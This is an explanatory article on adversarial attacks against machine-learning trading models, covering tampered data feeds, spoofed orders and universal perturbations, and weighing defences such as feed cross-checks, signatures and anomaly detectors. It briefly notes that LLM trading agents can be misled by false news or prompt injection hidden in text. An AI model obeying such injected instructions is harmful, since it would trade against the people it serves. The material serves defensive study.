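# Defending trading algorithms against adversarial attacks, and why latency, market noise and regulation make it hard

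## How can someone fool a trading model?

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to decide what to buy and sell in a financial market and to send the orders. It is the most common form of stock trading, according to *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021). The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes the firms that trade this way as a major source of liquidity, meaning orders for others to trade against, and says they can significantly affect prices. Older programs followed rules written by a trader. Many newer ones trade on forecasts of the next price move, made by a machine learning model trained on past market data. In high-frequency trading, positions and orders change within seconds or far less, too fast for a person to review each decision.

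Trading models share a weakness with neural networks that classify images. A small, deliberately chosen change to the input can often change the output completely, and in a trading system the wrong output may become an order. The risk depends mostly on who can alter the data as it moves through the system.

### From data feed to order

An exchange publishes a stream of messages about its market. *In-Network Market Prediction Using Machine Learning and Limit Order Books* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one common kind, the market-by-order feed. Each message reports a single instruction from a trader: its arrival time, whether it adds, changes or cancels an order, whether the order is to buy or sell, the price, and the number of shares. The feed is unencrypted. Some firms take it directly from the exchange, while other traders get their prices from a broker, often summarized as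 one record per minute.

Software then turns the raw data into features, the numbers the model uses, such as the average price over the past five minutes or the slope of the recent trend. The alpha model uses these features to forecast where a price will go. Execution logic turns the forecast into an order or a decision to do nothing. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) describes this logic as proprietary rules that account for transaction costs, latency (the delay between market data arriving and an order leaving), the queue of earlier orders and regulation.

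Pre-trade controls are automatic checks between the execution logic and the exchange that can block an order. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, summarising the FCA's review, reports that some firms place these controls at the server gateway, so that an order that breaches a threshold cannot leave the firm's systems. Such checks test features of the order itself, such as its size and price, so they are unlikely to block an order of ordinary size that follows from a manipulated forecast.

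The exchange keeps unfilled limit orders in a limit order book. A limit order sets the worst price its owner will accept. A bid is an order to buy at that price or lower, and an ask is an order to sell at that price or higher. Suppose a stock's book holds four orders.

| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | $10.03 | 400 |
| Ask | $10.02 | 200 |
| Bid | $10.00 | 300 |
| Bid | $9.99 | 500 |

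The best ask is $10.02, the best bid is $10.00, and the mid-price halfway between them is $10.01. A trader sends an order to buy 300 shares at up to $10.03. The exchange matches it with the cheapest sellers first, so the trader buys 200 shares at $10.02 and then 100 at $10.03. Among sellers at the same price, whoever came first trades first. The trade raises the best ask to $10.03 and the mid-price to $10.015. If the trader had bid only $9.99, the order would not have traded and would have joined the queue behind the 500 shares already waiting at that price.

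An order changes the book even while it waits to be filled, and many models take the book as their input. Goldblum and colleagues gave their models a size-weighted average, which is the sum of each price times the number of shares waiting there, divided by the total number of shares. For the book above, that gives about $10.0079. Adding the bid for 300 shares at $9.99 lowers the average to about $10.0047, although nobody has traded and the mid-price has not moved. Oddly, a bid lowers this average, because it adds weight at the low-priced end of the book. The change is only a third of a cent, but these models forecast very small moves.

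### What an attacker has to know

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as an input that closely resembles a genuine one, by some measure of distance, but changes the model's output to one the attacker chose. The difference between the two inputs is called the perturbation. This attack leaves the model itself unchanged, unlike poisoning, which corrupts the data a model trains on.

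NIST also sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its structure and training data, and can calculate how to change each input to push the output towards a mistake. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. Trading firms guard their models closely, so white-box attacks on them are mostly a research exercise. Researchers run them to get an idea of the worst case.

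Keeping a model secret gives it only limited protection, because attacks can transfer from one model to another. An attacker can train a substitute model on similar data, build a white-box attack on the substitute and use it on the real target. This often works, apparently because models that learn the same task draw similar boundaries between answers. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes an experiment in which attackers trained imitations of a bitcoin trading agent. Attacks built on the imitations significantly reduced the target agent's performance, even when the imitations were rather poor.

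Market data changes while an attacker is still calculating, a problem that someone attacking an image classifier doesn't face because the image stays the same. A perturbation made for the last half-hour of prices may be useless for the next. Because attackers can't see future prices, they need a universal perturbation, which is one fixed change that works on many inputs, including ones they have never seen.

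The idea comes from image recognition. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change $v$ that would alter a classifier's label for most natural images while staying too small to notice. Writing $k(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to image $x$, they required

$$\|v\| \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(k(x+v) \neq k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

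where $\xi$ caps the size of the change and $\delta$ is the share of images on which it may fail. Such changes turned out to exist for all six networks they tried. Under one of their two measures of size, a single perturbation changed the label of 78% to 94% of images that had played no part in building it. They also transferred: a perturbation built on one of the networks fooled each of the other five on more than half of the images.

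An attacker needs a trading model to make a particular forecast, such as a rise in price. Changing the model's answer achieves this only if it would otherwise have forecast a fall. Since the attacker does not know in advance what the model would forecast, the perturbation has to push every input towards the same answer. Researchers measure success by the targeted fooling rate, the share of inputs that the model assigns to the class the attacker wants.

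### Three places to interfere

Nehemya and colleagues consider three ways an attacker could tamper with the data feed. An intruder on the connection between broker and customer can alter the prices that reach one trading system. A malicious broker can alter the prices it sends to all its customers. An outsider who has broken into a broker's systems can alter prices that the broker then passes on unknowingly. In principle, all three attackers can change any number in the feed by any amount, but the risk of discovery limits them, since a large jump in price may trip a filter or catch a regulator's attention. A firm that takes its data directly from the exchange avoids the two broker attacks but still needs to protect its connection.

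An attacker can change the order book without breaking into any system, because anyone who can trade can add orders to it. Within moments the exchange sends each new order to every subscriber, including the trading systems the attacker hopes to mislead. This attacker has much less freedom than one who tampers with the data feed. They can add and cancel their own orders, in whole numbers of shares, but they cannot delete anyone else's or rewrite a past price. They also need money, since another trader may accept an offer they never meant to honour. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to give a false picture of supply or demand. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 outlawed it in the United States. Opportunities to spoof seem to be common, at least in cryptocurrency markets. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) estimates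 that 31% of large orders over four days in December 2024 could have spoofed the market, whether or not the traders intended it.

The remaining way to fool a trading model is through the text it reads. Nehemya and colleagues cite a case from 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's account to spread a false report of an explosion at the White House. US stocks briefly plunged, by $136 billion according to one newspaper. Traders and simple news-reading programs have faced that risk for years. It matters more for an LLM trading agent, a system in which a large language model reads data and news and decides the trade, because whoever writes the news writes part of the model's input. Zeng and colleagues list another danger for such systems, prompt injection, in which the text contains hidden instructions for the language model.

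Defences need to treat a tampered data feed differently from a misleading order. A tampered feed shows prices at which nobody traded or offered to trade, and a trader who compares it with a second copy from another supplier may well find the altered price. The same check won't expose an order placed to mislead, because the order is real. It has a price and a size, someone else can trade against it, and the exchange reports it correctly to everybody, so it appears in both copies. Fake news combines the two problems, since the feed can deliver exactly what someone published and the story can still be untrue.

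### Altering the feed: the 2021 experiment

Nehemya and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controls the feed. They used one-minute price records for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, from September 2017 to February 2018. Each input covered 25 consecutive minutes, divided into five blocks of five minutes. For each block, they calculated how the average price had changed, how much the price varied and which way it was heading. Adding the minute and the hour brought the total to 17 features. They trained three neural networks of different designs to predict whether the price would be higher or lower five minutes later. On data they had not seen, the networks correctly predicted the direction of between 65.6% and 68.3% of price moves.

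The researchers then built a universal perturbation for each network on each of five stocks, meant to make the network forecast a rise. They needed only 120 price windows, from three trading days in early January 2018. The change averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or two cents on a $100 share. They added each perturbation, unaltered, to data from the next six weeks.

The average targeted fooling rate was above 92%. The researchers had balanced their test data equally between windows that came before a rise and windows that came before a fall, so an undisturbed network should already forecast a rise about half the time. The attack therefore raised the rate from roughly 50% to over 92%, which is still almost complete control of the forecast.

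Random changes of the same size moved the rate by no more than 2 points on average, though this is also a net figure. In a companion test on fifteen stocks, the researchers counted unwanted flips separately. Random noise caused them in 16% to 18% of cases, and the chosen perturbation in 40% to 44%. The noise disturbed the networks, but it pushed about as many forecasts up as down, which is no use to an attacker who wants everyone to buy.

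The perturbations stayed fairly effective over time. They worked best in the first weeks and then slowly weakened. The exception was the week of February 2 to 8, 2018, when they did worst because the market fell sharply several times and a perturbation learned in calm trading had trouble making a crash look like a rise. They did better again the following week.

Nehemya and colleagues tested whether the attack transferred by building perturbations on one network and using them on the other two, with IBM and Apple shares. The targeted fooling rate stayed between about 93% and 95%. They call this a black-box test, but in NIST's terms it looks more like a gray-box attack, because all three networks had trained on the same data and shared the code that calculates the features. The researchers suspect that the shared code explains the result. The finding is therefore much more relevant to traders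 who all download the same open-source trading program than to a firm with its own features and data.

The experiment also had no execution logic to turn forecasts into orders, so nobody knows how much money the attack would have cost its victims. The researchers tried some defences, with discouraging results. Later forecasting models are vulnerable too. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) attacked a newer design trained on 360 S&P 500 stocks and, with white-box access, could double the slope of its price forecasts.

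### Trading against the model: the order-book experiment

Goldblum and colleagues asked how a trader could fool a model without altering the data feed. They used Nasdaq order-book data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from the first hour of each trading day in September and October 2019, recorded every hundredth of a second. Each input was one minute of the size-weighted average, or 6,000 numbers. The models predicted whether that average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

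The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Goldblum and colleagues point out that profitable models typically beat guessing by only a few percentage points. These results aren't directly comparable to the 67% in the other experiment because the tasks differ.

The attack added orders at the ten best buying and selling prices. The researchers capped the capital required, meaning the money the attacker would need if every order went through, at $100,000. For comparison, they also placed orders at random with a budget of more than $2 million. The results for one type of model, a plain multi-layer neural network, were as follows.

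| Stock | Accuracy before | Change with random orders | Change with chosen orders | Average capital for chosen orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 36.6% | −3.4 points | −29.3 points | $24,055 |
| General Electric | 36.9% | −3.2 points | −27.0 points | $23,853 |
| Nvidia | 35.7% | −1.3 points | −8.1 points | $49,556 |

For Ford stock, orders worth about $24,000, or 0.4% of the shares in the order book, cut the network's accuracy from 36.6% to about 7%, far worse than guessing. The attack cost less than a dollar on average, because few of the orders traded and prices rose about as often as they fell.

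The attack had little effect on Nvidia. Its shares cost around $180 at the time, compared with $9 for Ford, and about a fifth as many were traded. Because orders in this set-up must be for whole shares, the attacker could only move the average in coarse steps. Some stocks may be harder to attack than others, at least for models that rely on this kind of average.

In these white-box tests, the attacker also knew the correct answer for each minute and pushed the model away from it, which is how accuracy can fall so far below chance. They also saw the whole minute before choosing their first order, which would require knowing the future. Goldblum and colleagues call this scenario "entirely unrealistic" and use it to measure how fragile the models are.

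The researchers then tried an attack closer to what a real trader could do. They used universal perturbations, which are fixed in advance, to push the model toward a chosen forecast, and in most tests they built these on a different model from the one under attack. On Ford data, with orders totaling about 1% of the shares in the book, the perturbations turned between 9.5% and 40% of eligible forecasts (correct ones that did not already match the attacker's goal) into the forecast the attacker wanted. This attack was much weaker than the one with foresight, which had spoiled about 80% of one neural network's correct forecasts. A universal perturbation built and used on that same network fooled it on 36% of eligible forecasts.

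Testing a model only with direct attacks can make it look more robust than it is. On Ford, the recurrent network, which processes the prices one after another, held up best of the three models under direct attack, losing 14.6 points. But perturbations built on the other models fooled it more often than they fooled any other model. Goldblum and colleagues suspect gradient masking, in which the calculation that guides a white-box attack gives poor directions on such a network, so the attack fails even though the network is still vulnerable. An attacker can avoid this problem by using another model to calculate the perturbation.

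The experiment replayed market data from 2019. The simulation tracked which of the attacker's orders would have traded, but the other traders in the recording did not respond to them. In a live market, some would have reacted.

### Why withstanding noise proves little

Both experiments show that small deliberate changes can disrupt a trading model, even though training on noisy market data gives it plenty of practice at ignoring small random ones. The reason is geometric.

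In the simplest case, a model multiplies each of its $d$ inputs by a weight, adds up the results and forecasts a rise if the total exceeds a threshold. Random noise in some inputs raises the total and in others lowers it, so most of the effect cancels out, whereas an attacker can change every input to move the total the way they want, so the tiny effects add up. For a perturbation of overall length $r$ and weights of overall length $\|w\|$, the attacker can shift the total by $r\|w\|$, while noise of the same length typically shifts it by only about $r\|w\|/\sqrt{d}$.

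So for a model with $d$ inputs, noise has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than a chosen change to flip the same forecast. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that this rule also holds for more complicated models if the boundary between one answer and another is fairly flat near the input. With the 6,000 inputs of the order-book experiment, the noise would have to be about 77 times larger than the chosen change.

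The 77 is only an illustration, because an order-book attacker cannot set 6,000 numbers independently. An order placed in the tenth second, for example, is usually still in the book in the eleventh. Fawzi and colleagues also studied attackers with limited freedom, and the limits help the defender less than one might expect. If the attacker can move the input only within a randomly chosen set of $m$ directions, the smallest successful change grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/m}$. With 1% of the directions available, the change must be about ten times larger, which is still far smaller than random noise would need to be. The directions available under an exchange's rules are not random, so the true factor for a trader could be higher or lower. A firm that tests its model by adding noise to old data learns how the model copes with glitches, but almost nothing about how it would cope with an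 opponent.

An attacker who causes a wrong forecast does not necessarily profit from it. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) simulated a small market with 40 investors and one market maker, a trader who continually offers to buy and sell. As in the other experiments, deliberately chosen changes to the order book reduced a forecasting model's accuracy far more than noise of the same size. Miot then let an attacker place real orders in the simulated market. The market maker's average profit fell to 67% of its undisturbed level, but a trader placing random orders reduced it to 71%, so choosing the orders deliberately did little extra damage. The attacker lost about 50,000 on average, in the simulation's own currency. Part of the benefit went to the ordinary investors, whose average loss shrank from 4,000 to 2,000.

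## Can false data be filtered out before the model sees it?

A firm can check its data before turning them into features. Nehemya and colleagues note that some trading systems already discard abnormal prices, because software bugs and mistaken orders often put wrong numbers into market feeds. These filters work best against accidents, because an attacker can choose a false price that looks normal.

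The table gives the most that each kind of filter can do against a tampered feed, misleading orders and false news.

| Filter | Tampered feed | Misleading orders | False news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range and outlier checks | Stop large changes | Stop very large orders | No help |
| Smoothing and rounding | Weaken random errors more than chosen changes | Same | No help |
| Comparing feeds | Exposes the change, if the feeds are independent | No help | Exposes an altered copy, but not an untrue story |
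| Authentication | Exposes any change made after signing | No help | Proves who published the story, but not that it is true |
| Ignoring parts of the order book | No help | Reduces the effect | No help |

### Checking the size of a price move

A range check rejects impossible values, such as a negative price. An outlier check rejects any new price too far from the last accepted one, with the limit based on how much the price has varied recently. The system can then reuse the last accepted price or stop trading until the data look normal again.

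The perturbation in the 2021 feed-tampering experiment averaged 3.6 cents on shares priced at around $141. Suppose such a share has a daily volatility of 1.5%. Random moves grow with the square root of time, and a US trading day has 390 minutes, so a typical one-minute move is

$$\frac{1.5\%}{\sqrt{390}} \approx 0.08\%,$$

or about 11 cents. The perturbation is a third of that. An outlier check that rejects moves of more than five times the typical size would let the price move 54 cents either way, which leaves the attacker fifteen times as much room as they need.

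Tightening the band doesn't solve the problem. To catch a 3.6-cent change by its size alone, the firm would have to reject every move of 3.6 cents or more. If one-minute moves follow a normal distribution, about 74% of genuine ones are at least that large, so the filter would reject them too and leave the model with little to trade on.

Real markets also produce more extreme values than a normal distribution would. In *StochLOB*, Abolghasemi, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) studied the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They measured order flow, which is the balance of buying and selling pressure as traders add, cancel and fill orders. They estimated a tail index of 1.62, so the chance of a value larger than $x$ falls roughly as $x^{-1.62}$. Doubling a filter's threshold would therefore cut its false alarms only to about a third. With a normal distribution, raising the threshold from three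 standard deviations to six would cut them by a factor of more than a million. Because the estimate is for order flow, it applies most directly to filters for order-book data. Thresholds also have to differ between markets, because Harrison (2022), in *Essays in High Frequency Trading and Market Structure*, found that noise in price feeds varies greatly between assets and between exchanges.

An outlier check is still worth having because it takes little computation, catches crude tampering, and limits how far an attacker can move any one price. But an attacker can do a lot of damage within that limit.

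### Smoothing and rounding

Smoothing replaces each price with an average over several minutes or updates. This reduces random errors, which partly cancel, but not an error that an attacker adds equally to every price in the average. If each of five one-minute prices contains an independent error of 3.6 cents, their average is typically off by 1.6 cents. But an attacker who raises all five prices by 3.6 cents raises the average by the full 3.6 cents.

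The 2021 experiment supports this. Its networks were given summaries of five-minute blocks and still forecast the attacker's intended rise more than 90% of the time.

Rounding has a similar weakness. If the firm rounds every price to the nearest ten cents, a change of 3.6 cents usually disappears, but in about 36% of cases it pushes the price over a rounding boundary and changes the rounded price by a full ten cents. The average effect is still 3.6 cents. Rounding to the nearest dollar would hide the change in about 96% of cases, but it would also hide 89% of genuine 11-cent moves, which the model is meant to learn from. A firm might find a useful compromise for a model with a longer horizon, where the price moves that matter are much larger than the attacker's. Neither Nehemya and colleagues nor Goldblum and colleagues tested rounding as a defence.

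US exchanges already round prices somewhat by quoting most shares in whole cents. On a $141 share this hardly restricts an attacker, who can use changes of three or four cents. On a share below $50, however, 0.02% of the price is less than one cent. For Ford at $9 it is about a fifth of a cent, so the attacker would have to either leave the price alone or change it by a whole cent, which is over five times as much. Nehemya and colleagues suspected that cheap shares would be the safer target and suggested testing some below $100. Their method limited the overall size of the perturbation but did not require whole cents, so the attack may work less well on very cheap shares than they expected. An outlier check wouldn't catch a one-cent change, since genuine prices move by that much all the time.

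### Comparing one feed with another

Nehemya and colleagues propose buying the same market data from several brokers, comparing the copies and discarding whatever doesn't match. This should work much better than a size check because it compares the false price with the true price at the same moment, rather than with the price a minute earlier.

Nehemya and colleagues raise three objections. An individual trader may not be able to afford several subscriptions. Genuine feeds contain technical errors. Brokers around the world also deliver the same price at slightly different times, so genuine feeds will sometimes differ. They did not measure how often this happens, but researchers who study stock markets have.

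In the United States, each exchange sells a direct feed of its own orders and trades. Exchanges must also report to a slower consolidated feed, the Securities Information Processor (SIP), which publishes the best bid and ask nationwide. *Scaling of inefficiencies in the U.S. equity markets* (Ring, Van Oort and colleagues, 2019) works through an example of how the two feeds can differ. An order arrives at the New York Stock Exchange's site in Mahwah, New Jersey, and raises the best bid for a share from $9.98 to $9.99. The exchange's direct message reaches a data centre in Carteret, in the same state, after 282 microseconds (millionths of a second). The consolidated message has to pass through the SIP's computers first and arrives after 379 microseconds. For the 97 microseconds in between, the feeds received in Carteret differ by one cent, although neither contains false data.

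In *Fragmentation and inefficiencies in US equity markets*, Tivnan, Dewhurst and colleagues (2019) counted such mismatches for the 30 large companies in the Dow Jones index throughout 2016. They used a single clock in Carteret, so errors between clocks could not distort the result. They found 120 million mismatches, or about 20 per second. Half lasted less than 0.63 milliseconds, and the typical gap was one cent. Ring and colleagues extended the count to about 2,900 companies and found roughly 525 mismatches per second. Larger gaps that also lasted longer than 0.545 milliseconds were much rarer, but less so among smaller companies.

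| Companies | Disagreements in 2016 | Share over one cent and over 0.545 ms | Typical largest gap in those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow 30 | 120 million | 2.4% | 2.3 cents |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | 1.13 billion | 4.5% | 3.4 cents |
| Rest of the Russell 3000 | 1.89 billion | 5.8% | 4.5 cents |

The last column shows that some honest gaps are as large as the 3.6-cent attack, but they end much sooner. To change a one-minute record, an attacker has to keep the false price in place for the whole minute, nearly 100,000 times as long as the median honest gap. A trader who works with one-minute data can ignore any gap that disappears within a few seconds and investigate the rest.

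A few mismatches not caused by an attack would still get through. The longest in the Dow data lasted three hours, and the largest was over $4,900, many times the price of any share in the index. Such cases raise the average duration to 0.074 seconds. With that average, at most one mismatch in 800 can have lasted a full minute, or no more than about 20 per stock per day, and the true number is probably far lower. These figures are from 2016, and the SIP has become faster since then.

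Retail brokers are a harder case than exchange feeds because they may start and end each minute at slightly different times. On the $141 share, two honest brokers whose clocks differ by half a second would typically report closing prices for each minute about one cent apart. If the clocks differed by seven seconds, the typical gap would be about as large as the attack. The objection about time differences is therefore partly valid for a trader with careless data suppliers, but better timestamps can fix the problem.

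Trades that appear out of order also complicate the comparison. *Price Discovery and the Accuracy of Consolidated Data Feeds* (2018) reports that 60% or more of trades in heavily traded stocks appeared out of sequence on the consolidated feed. A firm that matches the feeds trade by trade would therefore raise constant false alarms. It would do better to match trades by the exchange's own timestamps, or to compare prices over a short interval.

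The delay matters more for a high-frequency firm. If it waits for the slower feed before every trade, it loses the advantage it paid for. It can instead trade on the direct feed, check each price against the consolidated feed a few milliseconds later, and stop if the two differ. A false price could still cause some bad trades, but the firm would not be misled for weeks. Live comparison is possible. Ring and colleagues describe a case in which US regulators fined a market maker whose algorithms compared the two feeds and reacted to differences to avoid giving customers the best price. Tivnan and colleagues report that Goldman Sachs's private trading venue combined both feeds and used the consolidated one as a backup.

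The cost of a second source depends on which feeds the firm already has. Tivnan and colleagues put the price of direct feeds at around $130,000 a month, and the consolidated feed is considerably cheaper. A firm that already pays for direct feeds can therefore add the consolidated feed for a small part of its data budget. A person trading from home on one-minute prices doesn't need a direct feed, only a second supplier that is independent of the first.

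Feeds from two brokers may not be independent. If both brokers buy their data from the same company, a change made there will appear in both feeds. Even when two feeds are independent, a firm can't tell which one is false by comparing them. If a mismatch lasts, the safe response is to stop trading, which may be enough for an attacker. A third feed lets the firm go with the majority.

An attacker who knows about the comparison can keep each change within the tolerance, so if the firm ignores gaps of up to one cent, the attacker can still alter prices by one cent. On a $141 share, that is less than a third of the average change in the experiment and less than a fiftieth of what the outlier check would have allowed. Nobody seems to have measured how well the attack works with changes that small. Cross-checking is still the most promising of these filters against a tampered feed, and Nehemya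 and colleagues' objections seem too pessimistic for anyone who trades over minutes.

### Proving where the data came from

Authentication can detect tampering even when the false price looks normal. The sender signs each message digitally with a secret key, and the recipient checks the signature with a matching public key. If someone has changed even one digit on the way, the check fails. The signed part should include a sequence number and a time, because otherwise an intruder could delete messages or replay old ones without invalidating any signature. Checking takes a little time, which matters mainly to the fastest firms.

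The protection depends on who signs the data. If the broker signs, the customer can detect tampering on the connection between them. But the broker's signature doesn't protect against a dishonest broker, who can sign false prices, or a hacker who alters prices before the broker's system signs them. If the exchange signs, the customer can detect changes made by either one. However, many brokers send one-minute summaries, which the exchange never signed. Customers would also need the original messages to recalculate the summaries or at least check samples of them.

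Signatures offer no protection against misleading orders, because these are real orders that the exchange would sign correctly. The Dodd-Frank Act, as quoted by Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), defines spoofing by the trader's intent, which no field in the message records. Cancelling an order is also weak evidence of spoofing. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) cite a finding that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq and that half of all orders last less than a second.

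### Filtering the order book

Since the misleading orders are real, a firm can only decide how much they should influence its model. It could, for example, make the model's input less sensitive to small orders. The Nvidia result in Goldblum and colleagues' experiment suggests that this might help. Deliberately chosen orders reduced the accuracy of the three Nvidia models by 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points, compared with 14.6 to 29.3 points for the Ford models.

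The researchers attribute the difference to attackers having to order whole shares. When the book holds few shares, each one added moves the size-weighted average further, so an attacker can adjust it less precisely. Price also matters, because the $100,000 limit on capital would buy about 11,000 Ford shares but only about 550 of Nvidia. Successful attacks on the plain neural network also had to be more conspicuous for Nvidia, averaging 2.4% of the shares in the book, compared with 0.4% for Ford.

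This is encouraging, but it's a property of the stock, not a filter that a firm can install. The result may also partly reflect the method of attack, which calculated ideal orders in fractions of a share and then rounded them. Rounding can make the attack fail even when another combination of whole shares would have worked. Goldblum and colleagues did not search for such combinations, and they left Nvidia out of their more realistic tests with universal perturbations.

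Thinly traded stocks are not necessarily safe either. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in simulated markets that spoofing was much less profitable, and harmed other traders less, when liquidity was high. This points the other way from the Nvidia result, but Goldblum and colleagues counted wrong forecasts, while Gu and colleagues looked at profits. A firm should probably test each stock rather than assume that either kind is safe.

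A firm could also cap the size of the orders its model counts. In the simulations of *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), traders who read the order book suffered more as the spoof orders grew, up to a limit, so a cap should reduce the damage. But spoofers can split a large order into small ones. According to *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), spoofers often place orders at several price levels within milliseconds. Public US data do not identify the trader behind each order, so the pieces are difficult to add together.

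Wang and colleagues tried ignoring part of the order book. Their simulated market had 64 ordinary traders and one opportunist, who bought early and sold later. In some runs the opportunist also spoofed, placing large buy orders just behind the best bid to push up the price before selling. Some ordinary traders ignored the order book and relied on their own estimates of value. Others used recent orders and trades to learn which prices were likely to be accepted, so the spoofer could mislead them.

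The researchers let the learning traders ignore one price level on each side of the order book. Ignoring the best bid and ask hurt the traders, because those prices carry the most information, but ignoring the second level, where the spoof orders usually sat, did little harm. In the market where learning worked best, spoofing reduced the ordinary traders' combined gains from about 42,100 to 41,700 in the simulation's currency. When they all ignored the second level, their gains returned to about 42,100.

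The spoofer could respond by moving its orders to another price level, but orders further from the best price affected the market less and earned the spoofer less, so the filter would still have helped. However, the simulation made defence easier by having the spoofer use one level at a time, while real spoofers may use several. The market also had stable outcomes in which nobody used the filter, because no trader could gain by being the only one to adopt it. Much of the benefit came from many traders ignoring the false orders at once, which kept the price from moving.

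An exchange could impose the same restraint on everyone by hiding the best few price levels. Wang and colleagues simulated this too, and their results show how much the lost information reduces ordinary traders' gains. The table gives those traders' combined gains, with a range where the market could settle in more than one way. The opportunist was free to spoof in every column of figures except the first.

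| Market | Full book, no spoofing | Full book | One level hidden | Four levels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shocks to value | 42,225 | 41,793 | 41,948 | 41,664–41,672 |
| Large shocks to value | 41,700–41,869 | 41,710 | 41,192–41,593 | 39,680 |

In the calmer market, hiding one level of the order book made spoofing unprofitable, and the ordinary traders recovered about a third of their losses from it. Chance could explain part of this small gain. Hiding four levels left them worse off than spoofing had. In the market with large shocks, hiding even one level did more harm than good, and with four hidden, the traders stopped learning from the book entirely. By the time a hidden order became visible, the share's value had often changed and the order was no longer very informative.

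## Can a detector recognise manipulated inputs?

A filter usually checks one price or order at a time against a fixed rule. A detector examines the model's whole input, such as 25 minutes of prices, and estimates whether someone has tampered with it. In principle, it could detect a suspicious pattern in prices that look ordinary individually. A detector performed poorly in the 2021 feed-tampering experiment, but the test was small, and a larger one might have produced better results.

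### From score to decision

A supervised detector trains on examples labelled as genuine or attacked. The defender can produce the attacked examples by attacking its own model, but the detector may then miss attacks of a different kind. An unsupervised detector trains on ordinary data and flags whatever looks unusual. It needs no examples of attacks, but plenty of unusual market data is genuine.

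*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection for Finding Fraud in the Futures Market* (DeLise, 2023) describes a popular unsupervised design, the autoencoder, which is a neural network that compresses each input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. It has little room to store detail, so it rebuilds common patterns well and rare ones badly. The size of the error is the anomaly score. A related design trains a network to map inputs to points close to a centre, and uses each point's distance from the centre as the score.

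The detector raises an alarm when an input's score is above a threshold chosen by the firm. A lower threshold improves recall (the share of attacked inputs the detector catches) but raises the false positive rate (the share of genuine inputs it wrongly flags).

The firm also has to decide how the system should respond to an alarm. It could skip the trade, make a smaller one, check a second data feed, or stop and call a person. Skipping a purchase usually costs little, but skipping a sale can cost much more if the firm is trying to get rid of shares in a falling market.

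### The 2021 detector test

Nehemya and colleagues gave the defender advantages they call unrealistic. The defender knew the exact perturbation, the data used to build it and the share of inputs under attack. The attacker also could not adjust the attack to avoid detection.

The researchers trained two supervised detectors on the price windows they had used to build the attack, after adding the perturbation to 10% of them. One was a nearest-neighbour detector, which gives each new window the label of the most similar windows in its training data. The other was a neural network. They tested both on data from each of the next six weeks, again with 10% of the windows under attack.

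The nearest-neighbour detector did not identify the attacked windows. The neural network found more of them, but it also flagged so many genuine windows that the researchers judged it unreliable. Both detectors got worse as the weeks passed, so a defender would have to retrain them every few weeks. The researchers also warn that a complex detector could be too slow for high-frequency trading.

The nearest-neighbour result isn't surprising, because the perturbation changes a window much less than genuine windows can differ from one another. The closest match to an attacked window is therefore likely to be a genuine one, especially when 90% of the training data are genuine.

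The neural network may have had too few examples to learn from, since only about 12 of its 120 training windows would have contained the perturbation. A defender who knew the perturbation could add it to years of old prices and produce as many examples as they liked. The training windows also covered only three days, which may be partly why the detectors' performance worsened so much over time. The test shows that a quickly built detector fails, but a well-trained one might do better.

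### Does a detector have to predict the market?

Nehemya and colleagues suggest another explanation. They argue that a detector has to model and predict the market's normal behaviour to recognise manipulated data, and that the whole trading system already has difficulty doing this.

A detector has to judge whether the prices it has received are plausible, which is a different task from forecasting where the price will go next. That judgement depends largely on how much the price normally moves, which is easier to estimate than its direction. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined one day of trading in five Nasdaq stocks. One-minute returns were uncorrelated with earlier ones, so past moves were little help in predicting the direction of the next. But volatile periods clustered, so the size of recent moves helped to predict the size of the next.

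Even perfect knowledge of normal volatility might not be enough, because the attack is so small. Suppose the defender knows the exact perturbation and genuine one-minute price changes are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best possible detector then measures how closely the price changes in a window match those that the perturbation would add. If it is set to catch 90% of attacked windows, it will wrongly flag a share

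$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{\|\Delta v\|}{\sigma}-1.28\right)$$

of genuine ones. Here $\|\Delta v\|$ is the overall size of the minute-to-minute changes that the perturbation adds, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

In the earlier example of the $141 share, typical one-minute moves are 11 cents. If the attacker moved each of the 25 prices up or down by 3.6 cents at random, the best detector would wrongly flag about 16% of genuine windows. If the attacker changed direction at most once every five minutes, there would be far fewer sudden jumps to detect, and the best detector would wrongly flag about 64%. This slower pattern could still mislead a network that reads five-minute averages, as those in the 2021 experiment did.

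The main difficulty is that ordinary price noise can hide the attack, and a better forecast of direction would do little to help. The problem gets worse in turbulent markets, and if volatility doubled, the 16% would rise to about 56%. A detector of any design tuned in the calm of early January 2018 would therefore have had trouble in February's falling market.

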